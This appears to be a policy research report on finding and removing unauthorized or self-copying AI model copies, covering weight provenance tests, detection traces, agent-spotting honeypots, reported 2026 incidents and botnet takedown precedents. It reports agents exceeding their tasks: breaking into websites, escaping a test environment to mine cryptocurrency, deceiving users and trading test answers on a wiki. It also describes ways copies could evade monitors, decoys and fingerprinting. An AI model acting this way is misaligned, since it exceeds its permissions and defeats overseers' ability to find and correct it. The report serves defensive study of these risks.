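Merging combines the weights of several models, so the result has more than one parent. The best recent evidence comes from image generators, where *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) found that a merged model's fingerprint lies between those of its parents. Its method usually traced lightly altered models to the right base, but rarely after heavy fine-tuning for a new style. *modelDNA* (2026) aims to identify which models went into a merge from a sample of the weights.

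Distillation trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model starts from its own random numbers, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent under their definition. That definition suits an overseer who wants to delete every copy, because a distilled model contains none of the original's weights, but it doesn't suit one worried about a dangerous ability, which the new model may have learned. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), US agencies believe that six leading Chinese developers distilled American frontier models on an industrial scale. A search for stolen weights would not flag the resulting models.

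### A copy that can change itself

Most of these results concern models that people altered for ordinary reasons. A system that has its own weights and a GPU could fine-tune each new copy, and it would have access to the published tests. Hashes would no longer match after the first change. Tests that depend on a secret, such as planted questions or an undisclosed training order, would be more reliable because the system could not check whether they would still identify a copy.

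An escaped system may not have the computing power to change itself through heavy retraining, which can also damage the model, as it did in three of Kuditipudi and colleagues' cases. A system that copies itself to preserve its goals would also have a reason to limit retraining, since it might change those goals. But these drawbacks may be small where investigators can only ask the model questions, because the models in Nasery and colleagues' study remained useful.

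An escaped copy also might not answer questions. Investigators can easily send 3,000 prompts to a commercial chatbot, but an agent on a hijacked server may have no public interface. They would then need access to the machine or enough of the agent's text to identify the model.

*Fingerprints Run in the Family* proposes a registry with a fingerprint for each base model, in which a system far from every entry starts a new branch. That makes sense for honest developers. But few organizations can train a frontier model from scratch, so a very capable model on a hijacked server that resembles nothing in the registry is more likely to be an altered or distilled copy than a new model. Even if the copy is well disguised, only those few organizations could have trained the original.

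Provenance also says nothing about agent files, such as the notes that helped later copies in the household-device experiments.

### Open weights: giving up the inventory on purpose

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot keep a complete inventory of copies. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the weights, so no central source shows how far open models have spread, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes. The usual substitutes are counts of downloads and published derivatives. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face in March 2026.

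Such counts measure popularity but do not show how many copies are running. A company may download a file once and run it on a thousand servers, while an automated test may download the same file a thousand times and never use it. License terms do not reliably track copies either. Meta's license for Llama 3 requires products built with the model to acknowledge it, but an acknowledgment on a website does not show which machines run the model, and some developers leave it out. In 2024, the makers of a model called Llama3-V did not credit the model they had derived it from. According to Nasery and colleagues, the makers withdrew Llama3-V after members of the public questioned it and recognized its origin.

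In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report describes much of this use as hard to track, because someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The chairs compare the models with the Chinese telecommunications equipment that Congress paid $5 billion to remove, but consider tracing a model's derivatives "far harder than locating a piece of equipment".

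According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model website over the preceding year. The summary also says that Airbnb uses customized Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day, and that DoorDash said it had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so the developers had no customer records showing where their models were running.

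DoorDash could produce its figures when the committees asked, so a company can keep an inventory of the models it uses. But a user who doesn't want to be found would not hand one over. The chairs wrote about dependence on China, not self-copying systems, and their evidence comes from three companies they chose as illustrations. Still, the difficulty they describe comes from open release, so it would be the same for an American model.

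The third company, Anysphere, makes the coding tool Cursor. It announced its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without mentioning that the model was built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat's *Cursor’s Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer discovered this within hours by finding Kimi's name in plain text in Cursor's network traffic. The developer didn't need a provenance test, but a system trying to hide would be unlikely to leave its name in the traffic.

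A provenance test might have had trouble linking Composer 2 to its base model. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), an Anysphere executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model, which means the additional training took about three times as much. Llemma, the most heavily retrained model that Zhu and colleagues highlight, had extra training equal to little more than a third of its base model's, measured in tokens. Tokens and computing are not quite the same measure, but commercial retraining has clearly gone well beyond what that study covered.

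*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs recommend a standard for model provenance and an "AI bill of materials", which would list a product's components, including the models inside it. Three people told Reuters that the Trump administration has also discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Both measures would tell customers more about law-abiding companies, but they would not list servers, and an intruder running a model on a hijacked machine would not disclose it.

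Knowing a copy's base model may also reveal little about how the copy behaves. The House report says that someone could reduce the refusal rate of the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, from about 95% to 3–6% for an estimated $4,400. A registry entry for the original would then describe a model that refuses far more often than the modified copy.

There are still good reasons to publish weights. In *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), the committee chairs acknowledge that open models can offer competitive abilities, lower costs and more customization. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States, so it does not have to send customers' messages to Alibaba. Open weights also let researchers repeat each other's experiments, and most of the provenance tests described here exist because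 their inventors could examine open models. Users also benefit when a developer cannot find their copies, because it cannot withdraw them or raise the price.

These benefits make it easy to justify publishing a model that could do little harm on its own. But if the model can break into servers and install itself, publishing it also means the developer permanently gives up the ability to correct or recall it. A developer that keeps the model closed can still publish it later, though waiting does less good once other developers have released models of similar ability.

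### What a match means in each case

In case A, if the extra instance in the developer's data center uses the approved weight file, its hash matches and a provenance test finds nothing wrong. If the model has retrained itself, the hash no longer matches, and the developer can compare the weights to find which version it started from. Inference verification can also detect the change from the model's answers.

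Provenance is most useful in case B, where a copy has reached a cloud company abroad. A match would confirm the leak and justify a wider search. A hash is enough to identify an unaltered file, but identifying an altered one requires comparing its weights with the original's. Sending the suspect file to the developer is safer than sending the original to a foreign investigator, which would create another copy to protect. If the cloud company won't provide the file, secret questions may still work if the developer planted them before the leak and the copy responds to them.

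For an open-weight model on rented or hijacked GPUs (case C), a match with Kimi K2.6 proves little, but an altered version can be more informative. If two hijacked servers in different countries hold the same unpublished fine-tuned file, the intrusions probably have a common source. A system could avoid such exact matches by retraining every copy differently, but comparing the weights might still show that the copies are more closely related to each other than to the public model.

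In case D, the owner of a gaming computer could compare the hash of a suspicious 14 GB file with those on a model host's website and learn within minutes that the file is Qwen3.6-27B. The owner would still have to work out who put it there.

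## Detecting unauthorized deployments

A provenance test can identify a suspicious model, but investigators first need a clue, which usually comes from a side effect of running the model. An instance uses processors and power, its weights have usually arrived over a network, and an agent that does anything useful has to contact other computers. Different people see each of these traces, and every trace has common innocent causes.

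| Trace | Who can see it | Cost of collecting it | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained job on a cluster | The developer | Low, since clusters already record jobs | An experiment that someone forgot to label |
| Unusual access to weight files | The developer's security team | Low, if access is already restricted | Backups and maintenance |
| Unexpected processor or power use | The machine's owner or operator | Low, plus a meter the instance cannot alter | Tests and late-running jobs |
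| Large transfer | Network operators at both ends | Moderate, for storing traffic records | Backups and downloads of open models |
| Model server that answers strangers | Anyone who scans the internet | A well-connected computer and staff time | A careless owner |
| Contact with a decoy | The decoy's owner | From about $1,000 to over $10 million a year | Automated scanning, if the decoy is public |
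| Odd payments | Cloud companies, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges | Little money, but some of customers' privacy | A new or unusual customer |
| Complaint about an attack | The victim | Nothing to collect, but a lot to check | A human attacker |

### Inside the developer's data center

A developer can see and compare most of these traces in its own data center. If a job has no owner, the developer can check which files it loaded and whether its computing time matches the logged requests.

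METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, assessed the risk of rogue deployments at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's summary of the results, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. Monitors caught over 80% of misbehavior in artificial scenarios. Suppose starting an extra instance took four suspicious steps. At an 80% catch rate, an agent would complete all four unnoticed 0.16% of the time if the monitor judged each step independently. But a monitor that accepts a false explanation for one step may accept it for the rest, which would make the agent more likely to go unnoticed.

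In 25 of the real cases listed in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an agent knowingly went beyond its task and deceived people. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all the listed incidents if companies applied it. However, the list contains only incidents that somebody noticed, so an agent that successfully erased its logs would probably not be on it.

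A developer can also plant decoys. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), at the think tank IAPS and other organizations, suggest files that look like model weights and raise an alert when anyone reads, edits or moves them. False alarms should be rare because no legitimate task needs these files. The cheapest decoys, such as fake passwords and documents, cost about $50 to set up and $1,200 a year to run. They have exposed real intruders, including one who stole a fake credential from the software company Grafana Labs and set off the alarm by testing it.

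A developer who plants fake weights would catch an agent that went looking for weights to steal, but not one that already had permission to load the real file and used it to start an extra instance. The developer also has to hide the list of decoys from any agent that helps administer the developer's storage.

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that researchers linked to Alibaba described an experimental agent that broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without approval. Mining keeps processors busy, as running a model does, so checking for activity on machines that should be idle could reveal either.

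### Transfers and payments outside

In Palisade Research's experiments, an agent could move a weight file of about 119 GB to the next machine. Security specialists told Live Science that such a transfer would probably stand out on a monitored company network. It is much harder to notice at a cloud company whose customers download open-weight models every day.

Payments could reveal a group of copies that rent their own servers, for example if many new accounts draw on the same source of money. No published study appears to have measured how well this works for AI systems.

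### Scans for exposed model servers

Anyone can search the internet for model servers that accept requests from the public. Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on and has no built-in password. If an owner opens it to the network without a firewall, anyone can use the model.

In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the public IPv4 internet (the older, smaller set of addresses) for such servers every day from February 14, 2025 to February 13, 2026. They found 152,137 addresses in total, but only 16,059 on the last day. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, 26.4% on only one day, and about 10% on at least 90 days. Addresses only roughly correspond to servers, because network operators reassign them and one machine can appear under several.

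A separate project by the security company SentinelOne and Censys, which maps the internet, recorded 175,108 hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that 13% of those hosts accounted for nearly 76% of observations. An investigator with limited time could therefore start with that fairly small, stable group.

The two studies differ on how easily anyone could reach the servers' owners. Xu and colleagues traced 47% of their observations to ten cloud and hosting companies, which could warn their customers. SentinelLABS found 56% of hosts on telecom companies' networks, which include home connections. Part of the difference is probably because Xu and colleagues counted a server once for each day it was visible, which gives more weight to machines that are always on. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of its hosts.

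These studies show that regular scans of the whole IPv4 internet are practical, but the scans mostly find carelessly configured servers. A server's reply lists its installed models but does not show whether anyone gave permission to run them. A server behind a firewall does not reply, so a scan would find a rogue copy only if its server was as badly configured as the others.

Exposed servers also matter because an agent could use them without an account. It could keep its files on one machine and send requests to a model on a stranger's server, with the stranger paying for the electricity. Nearly half the hosts that SentinelLABS observed advertised the ability to use tools, which agents need. But many of the models are weak. By January 2026, about 6,400 servers a day offered a model with only 135 million parameters, according to Xu and colleagues, although servers often hold several models.

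### Decoys that recognize agents

A decoy server, or honeypot, imitates a vulnerable machine and records what visitors do. Palisade Research has built one to look for AI agents. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) reports that the decoy used ten internet addresses in several countries, some with sensitive-sounding names. The text shown to visitors contains hidden instructions, which a language model might follow but a person or simple program would not. The decoy also measures how quickly visitors respond, because an agent is much faster than a person.

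Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that the decoy had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts by early 2026. Fourteen visitors followed the hidden instructions and were counted as potential agents, about one per 1.5 million attempts. Three of those also responded at an agent's speed and were counted as confirmed agents, about one per 7 million attempts. The project cost about $8,000 to set up and $2,000 a year to run.

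We cannot tell from these figures how common attacking agents are. Most visitors were probably automated programs looking for easy targets, and the method misses agents that ignore the hidden instructions. Palisade Research's project website, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, had already listed the same 14 potential and three confirmed agents after 16.6 million attempts. The next four million or more attempts added none, even though agents were becoming more common. Newer models are better at rejecting such instructions, which may partly explain this.

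*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) introduces decoys that do not depend on tricking the model in this way. These withhold something the agent wants until it supplies information. One imitates a service that stores passwords and keys, and releases them only after the agent names its model and writes several short work notes. Another identifies the software around the model from how it handles slow replies and secret text.

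In tests with 15 models, two of these decoys correctly identified the model in 90% to 92% of runs. Another was right 92% of the time about which of four agent programs was in use. The researchers' own agents were the only visitors, so these results do not show how often such a decoy would attract other agents, or whether it could tell an agent from a person.

Other decoys have measured interest in AI servers themselves. *OllamaDrama* (2026) reports active attempts to exploit a decoy that imitates an exposed Ollama server. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* describes a decoy that offered tools for AI agents from May to July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached it, of which 596 used the right protocol and 24 went on to exploit it. Somebody later tried three stolen credentials on a real Amazon cloud account, in two cases to run AI models. It is unclear whether the intruders were people or agents.

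A person may still control a system that has been confirmed to be an AI agent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend placing decoys near GPU clusters, cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, since an agent outside human control would probably need such resources. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to distinguish such an agent from a highly autonomous one that a person still controls.

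### How long outsiders took to notice agents in 2026

The best evidence about detecting agents from outside comes from agents that OpenAI was running. In early September 2026, Reuters reported that thousands of agents had used a German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The agents had used the wiki in May and June.

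The research lab Transluce searched the public records of urlquery.net, a service that opens a web address and publishes what it finds. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, identified about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. The activity went back to at least March 6, with weaker evidence from November 2025. The activity included three attempts to break into websites that held public data, apparently by agents whose task was only to look up statistics. The researchers linked two of the attempts to agents that OpenAI had confirmed were its own.

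Transluce published these findings on September 23, more than six months after March 6. The records had been public throughout, but nobody had known they were worth searching. Once people knew, they found much more within weeks. Zenity Labs' *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* reports about 1,000 more messages on four other services. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, added a Portuguese web archive to the search and found two more failed break-in attempts. Anthropic's July search of its own logs had followed the same pattern.

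Public records also have gaps. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining the case using only public data. They found that agents had probed a wider set of organizations, but some records had disappeared or were inaccessible, so the investigators could not rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* describes another case, involving searches of historical newspapers, in which both the model and its operator remain unknown.

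According to Fortune (2026), these agents had permission to use the web, unlike those that attacked Hugging Face. The case was therefore not strictly an unauthorized deployment. A rogue copy could leave similar traces, but no company could confirm that the copy was its own.

Model providers can notice attacks that pass through their services. In September 2025, Anthropic detected what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organizations. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that the attackers used a single provider, which gave Anthropic an unusually complete view of the operation. No provider has that view of a copy that runs its own weights. Its victims may see only an ordinary break-in because, as Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) notes, AI involvement often leaves no trace in security records.

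### Ten deployments among a million accounts

False alarms are as much of a problem here as in workload classification. Suppose a cloud company has a million accounts and ten of them run unauthorized deployments. A detector that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts will produce about ten true alarms and 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If each alarm takes half an hour to check, checking them all will take one person nearly three working years.

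Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would avoid 9,000 investigations, while a better catch rate would hardly help because the detector already finds almost all ten. One way to reduce false alarms is to act only when several signals agree. The figures in the table hold if each signal has the same error rates as the original detector and the signals' errors are independent.

| Signals that must agree | Real deployments flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
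|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

Requiring all three signals raises the chance of missing a deployment. If each signal detected only 80% of deployments, a search that required all three would find about five of the ten.

Signals are often correlated. High processor use and high power use are nearly the same measurement, so a busy but honest customer triggers both. If half of the 10,000 accounts that one signal wrongly flags also trigger the other, combining the two leaves 5,000 false alarms, compared with 100 if the signals were independent. A large transfer and a complaint from a victim make a better pair, because an honest customer who downloads a big file is no more likely than other honest customers to be named in a complaint.

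Several detection methods can also miss the same deployment. One that uses little computing power will be hard to see in processor records, electricity bills and payments, so combining these signals does little to find it.

Searching only the likeliest accounts also raises the chance that an alarm is real. If the date of a leak narrows the search to 1,000 accounts that rented suitable hardware soon afterward, the original detector would produce about ten false alarms. Investigators could check every alarm in a day and, if one of the accounts held the leaked copy, would very probably find it.

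A decoy catches few unauthorized deployments but raises few false alarms. Suppose one catches 5% of unauthorized deployments and wrongly flags one innocent account in a million. Among a million accounts with ten unauthorized deployments, it would average 0.5 real alarms and one false alarm, so a third of its alarms would be real. It could therefore show that an inventory of deployments was needed, though it could not produce one.

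### Slowing a worm so that defenders can notice it

Guan and colleagues, who built the self-copying worm at the University of Toronto, also propose defenses against it. Their worm left traces that network monitoring could detect. It made regular connections on unusual network ports, added its own login keys to machines and reused stolen passwords on multiple computers. The researchers warn that a worm designed to hide might not leave these traces.

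They therefore put as much weight on prevention. Companies could use AI to find their own security flaws before an attacker does, and automate patch testing so that they can install patches sooner. Removing unneeded software leaves fewer flaws to exploit. Checking every request for access, even from inside the network, makes it harder for an intruder to reach other systems. Dividing the network into small segments limits how many machines an infected computer can reach.

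The Toronto experiment did not test any of these defenses. Its network had no endpoint detection, antivirus or active firewall software, and every machine could reach every other, a layout the researchers call a worst case. Their proposals follow established security practice, but how much they would slow such a worm is unknown.

The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Suppose an average of eight machines were infected over those five days, and each had a 5% chance per day of triggering an alarm, independently of the others. The chance of at least one alarm would be 87%. More copies make a system's spread easier to detect, although finding every copy becomes harder. Guan and colleagues expect faster models and hardware to shorten the time a worm needs to spread.

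### When the system would prefer not to be found

Most of the systems in these studies were not trying to hide. OpenAI's agents wrote on a public wiki, and people still took months to notice. Detection rates from such cases therefore probably overstate how often a system that avoids attention would be detected.

Pasquini and colleagues tested a simple form of concealment by telling six models to give a false name. Accuracy fell from 95% to 8% for the method that relied on the name an agent gave. For a method that examined only the agents' writing, accuracy fell slightly, from 81% to 77%. But that method identified the model in only 36% to 54% of runs in the main tests, so the 81% and 77% probably reflect easier conditions.

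Agents can also learn to recognize decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an agent identified decoys built from public software in 97% of cases with a list of clues and 19% without one. They expect any decoy to lose value as knowledge of it spreads, and they use AI agents to design new ones.

Searches for known patterns can miss software that changes its code or behavior. Google has documented malware that uses the company's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's entire code every hour. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to vary their behavior more than earlier attackers did, and to spread their work over several providers so that none sees the whole operation. They propose an international exchange through which model providers, cloud companies and others would combine what they see.

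However, a system that hides by using less computing power gets less done, and one that hides by avoiding other computers cannot earn money or spread. In a study of 130 professional security testers, 52% of their commands went to decoys, and those who had only heard that there might be decoys worked more slowly and made less progress. It is unknown whether AI agents would react the same way, but a cautious system would have to spend some effort checking for decoys. Detection can therefore limit what hidden copies do even when it fails to find them, though it has no such effect on a copy that is only stored.

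### Finding copies in cases A to D

In case A, a frontier model starts an extra instance inside its developer's data center. The developer can detect this by combining job records, file access and computing time. These are separate measurements, and an innocent explanation for an anomaly in one would rarely explain anomalies in the others. The developer also has only thousands of jobs to explain, rather than a million customers. The main risk is that nobody examines the records, or that the model can change them.

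In case B, a copy has reached a cloud company abroad. The best signals are the transfer and the rental of a large server. They come from different organizations, so each can confirm the other. If the developer missed the transfer, the first sign may be a victim's complaint or contact with a decoy, possibly months later. An internet scan would help only if the copy's server accepted connections from unknown computers.

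In case C, investigators have to look for harmful behavior, such as break-ins or contact with decoys, because running an open-weight model on a rented server is not suspicious in itself. If the GPUs are hijacked, their owner is much more likely to notice than any outsider.

Running a small model on a gaming computer (case D) requires no large payments, and downloading it looks like downloading any other big file. A scan can find the model if the computer's owner or an intruder has left it open to the internet, but the scan reveals only an IP address. SentinelLABS notes that security teams often have no contract or legal authority allowing them to act on a machine in someone's home.

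## Removing copies when their number is unknown

Investigators can often get a rogue copy switched off once they find it, but the copies they have not found may be making more. The chance of removing every copy in a single sweep depends on how many there are, but over a longer period the outcome depends on whether overseers remove copies faster than the copies multiply.

### Copying against removal

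Let *g* be the average number of new copies that each copy makes per day, and *r* the rate at which overseers remove copies, as a share of existing copies per day. If there are *N* copies today, the expected number after *t* days is *N* × *e*^((*g* − *r*)*t*). This number shrinks only if *r* is larger than *g*, whether there are ten copies or a million, so overseers can be reducing the number of copies without knowing how many exist.

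Suppose copies double every three days when nobody interferes, in line with Zhou and Freeman's expectation that the doubling time on household devices is a matter of days. The growth rate *g* is then ln 2 / 3, or 0.23 a day. At a removal rate of *r*, a copy lasts 1/*r* days on average, so overseers have to remove the average copy within 1/*g*, or 4.3 days, including the time before anyone notices it.

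| Average life of a copy | Expected number after 30 days, starting with 1,000 | Time until there is a 95% chance that none are left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 51,000 | Never |
| 5 days | 2,500 | Never |
| 4 days | 570 | 385 days |
| 3 days | 46 | 85 days |
| 2 days | 0.3 | 34 days |
| 1 day | Practically zero | 13 days |

Small improvements matter most near the threshold. Shortening a copy's average life from four days to three cuts the cleanup time from more than a year to less than three months.

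If the copying rate *g* exceeds the removal rate *r*, the copies can still die out by luck while there are few of them. Let *q* be the chance that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. The copy is either removed before it is copied, with probability *r*/(*g* + *r*), or copied first, with probability *g*/(*g* + *r*). If it is copied, both resulting lines must die out, which has probability *q*². This gives *q* = (*r* + *gq*²)/(*g* + *r*), and the solution when *g* exceeds *r* is *q* = *r*/*g*. For *n* copies, the chance that all lines die out is (*r*/*g*)*ⁿ*.

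If overseers take ten days to remove the average copy, *r* is 0.1. A single copy then has a 43% chance of dying out, but ten copies have about a 0.02% chance of all dying out. If overseers relax to this slower rate too early, while one undiscovered copy remains, that copy has a 57% chance of starting a lasting new outbreak.

Copying could also be much faster than in this example. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a simulator that Palisade Research built from its experimental results. Using Claude Opus 4.6's measured speed and success rate, the simulator produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, which is a doubling every 53 minutes. To keep up, overseers would have to remove the average copy within 76 minutes. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of weakly defended targets, and the researchers call the result an upper limit. But the best success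 rate in their tests had risen from 6% to 81% within a year, so a value of *g* measured on last year's models may be far too low for this year's.

### Limited staff, limited hardware

This birth-death model makes four assumptions that are not quite true: the rates stay constant, copies behave independently, there are always more machines to take over, and every copy is active.

Removal rates tend to fall as an outbreak grows, because responders have limited time. If copies double every three days, their growth rate is about 0.23 per day, so a team that can clean 50 machines a day can keep up with at most 50/0.23, or about 216 copies. A single copy would reach that number in about 23 days, and the team would then fall further behind every day. An early response is therefore much more effective than a later one of the same size.

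Scarce hardware helps the overseers. Suppose *K* machines can each run at most one copy, and copies choose their targets at random from among them. As the machines fill up, more attempts hit machines that already have a copy, and the growth rate falls to *g*(1 − *N*/*K*). With *r* at 0.1, the number of copies levels off at 57% of *K*. *K* may be fairly small for a model that needs an eight-GPU server, but it could be in the millions for one that fits on a gaming computer.

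Patching reduces the number of available machines further. If owners protect a share *f* of them, only 1 − *f* of the attempts can succeed, and the outbreak shrinks once *f* exceeds 1 − *r*/*g*. Owners have to protect more than 57% of the machines when removal takes ten days, but only about 13% when it takes five. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to find how many people need a vaccine. Wiping a machine without patching it is a poor use of time because another copy can take it over again. An AI system that learned which machines were still vulnerable would waste fewer attempts than assumed here.

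Inactive copies are the model's biggest omission. A stored weight file makes no new copies, but someone or something could start it six months later, after the responders have moved on to other work.

Overseers can estimate the number of copies by comparing two separate searches, as ecologists do to count fish. Suppose the first search finds 60 copies and the second finds 50, including 30 that the first also found. The second search found half of the 60 copies already known. If it was equally likely to find any copy, its 50 are about half of the total, so there are about 100 copies. The estimate is too low if the same copies are hard to find in both searches, which is likely if some copies are hiding.

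### The order of a response

Removing copies takes several steps, and different people have the power to take them.

| Step | Who can act | Where borders get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the incident | The developer or the machine's owner | Some of the evidence may be on servers abroad |
| Revoke credentials | Whoever issued each account or key | Rarely, since a company can close its own accounts anywhere |
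| Notify hosts and cloud providers | The developer or a cybersecurity agency | A foreign company can ignore a request without legal force |
| Isolate machines | Owners, hosts and internet providers, or police with a warrant | A warrant generally has no force in another country |
| Patch the routes of spread | The software's maker, then each owner | Few authorities can make foreign owners install a patch |
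| Check for return | All of the above | Each sees only its own systems or networks |

Confirming an alert can take time that responders do not have. OpenAI changed its procedure after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). When a monitor reports that an agent may be doing something dangerous, staff now have to pause the activity unless they identify the report as a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

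Half an hour is a sensible limit for pausing an agent after its first suspicious step. In Palisade Research's tests, the agent whose chain crossed four countries took about 50 minutes per successful copy, so a pause within 30 minutes would often have come before the first copy. But the rule does nothing if the monitor doesn't flag the agent. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. It missed 20 of them all ten times and caught only eight every time.

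Revoking credentials is the fastest step an operator can take remotely. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator stop a single request, one agent or a whole company's account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for credentials the operator manages, but the product cannot stop a copy that uses a password stolen from someone else.

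Responders also have to decide whether to revoke everything immediately or keep watching to find more copies. Under the growth model, a three-day doubling time means the number of copies grows by about 26% a day. As a rough guide, waiting a day helps only if it lets responders find and remove more additional copies than are created in that time.

Notification has gone badly in real incidents. According to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The agent was not copying itself, but if its copies had doubled every three days, one would have become about 1,000 in that month.

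A cloud company can usually suspend a customer under its own terms of service, without waiting for a court. Hijacked machines are harder to remove copies from, because their owners may not respond or even know that the machines were hijacked. Since 2016, a US federal judge has been able to approve a single warrant for hacked computers in five or more judicial districts, so the FBI doesn't have to apply in each one. The warrant doesn't cover machines in Finland or India, and formal requests to other countries for legal assistance often take months.

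Wiping a machine removes the copy on it, but also destroys the logs that might show where that copy sent others. American agencies published voluntary guidance on such incidents in October 2026. It asks developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did and strengthen controls before restarting them, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Disconnecting the machine and copying its disk isolates the AI and preserves the logs, but takes longer than wiping the machine and creates another copy of the weights.

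In case A, where a frontier model starts an extra instance in its developer's data center, one company can take nearly all of these steps itself. In the other cases, the response is only as fast as the slowest organization whose machines hold a copy.

### What botnet takedowns have achieved

The closest precedent is the botnet, a network of hijacked devices that criminals control remotely. Police and technology companies have disrupted many botnets but have rarely removed one completely.

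| Botnet | Infected devices | Time until disruption | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Several million | About three months | Still on 1.7 million computers in late 2011 |
| Emotet | 1.6 million over ten months | More than six years | Returned after ten months |
| Qakbot | 700,000 | About 15 years | New attacks within four months |
| BadBox 2.0 | Over 1 million | 17 months after the original BadBox became public | Google counted over 10 million four months later |

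The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, but millions of owners had not installed it. Each infected computer calculated a daily list of internet addresses where it would look for orders. Researchers worked out the method and, with help from the organizations that manage internet addresses, registered or blocked those addresses first. This largely prevented Conficker's operators from using the infected computers. But the worm remained on the computers, and three years later Microsoft was still detecting it on 1.7 million of them.

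In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to install other malware. That April, they used Emotet's update system to send infected computers a program that deleted Emotet. It was back by November, with the help of machines that another botnet had infected. The FBI removed the Qakbot botnet in a similar way in August 2023, and Microsoft saw a new version of Qakbot in use that December.

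The BadBox 2.0 network shows how poorly removal works on cheap household devices. Many were sold with the malware already in their built-in software, so resetting them did not remove it. The security company HUMAN and its partners disrupted the network in March 2025, when they knew of over a million infected devices. In July, Google sued the network's alleged operators and put the number at more than ten million. Some of the increase probably reflects better counting, which suggests how little the defenders knew about the network's size when they acted.

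Most of these successes involved cutting copies off from their operators. Ordinary bots do little without orders, so cutting them off can stop most of the harm even if the malware remains. An AI agent that can plan for itself may not need orders. In that case, every copy would keep working, and defenders would have to clean the machines one by one, which has been the least successful part of past operations. A delete command would work only if the copies obeyed whoever controls a particular server, and a self-directed agent might not depend on such a server.

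The Toronto researchers emphasize that they designed their AI worm without a single point of control that a defender could take offline, as Jack Clark notes in *Import AI 467*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research. An AI agent can also change its approach after a failure, whereas the Conficker worm's developers had to write and release a new version.

Hardware would limit the spread of a large AI model more than it limited Conficker. Conficker took up less than a megabyte and could run unnoticed on an old office computer. A 27-billion-parameter model takes up 13.5 GB at four bits per parameter, more than 13,000 times as much, and keeps a powerful graphics card busy. Fewer machines can run it, and their owners have more reason to notice an intruder, so an outbreak the size of Conficker's seems much less likely for models this large. Agents that use a rented or shared model running elsewhere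 are limited instead by the supply of model access, because their own files would fit anywhere Conficker did.

### Drastic global options

If ordinary removal failed, a government might consider measures that affect every machine in a region or the whole world. Vermeer, at RAND, examined three such measures that the United States could in principle take quickly by itself. In the scenario, which METR had also described in 2024, an AI system copies itself across the world's computers. Vermeer adds the assumption that the system poses an imminent catastrophic threat, because a lesser threat would not justify the damage the measures would cause.

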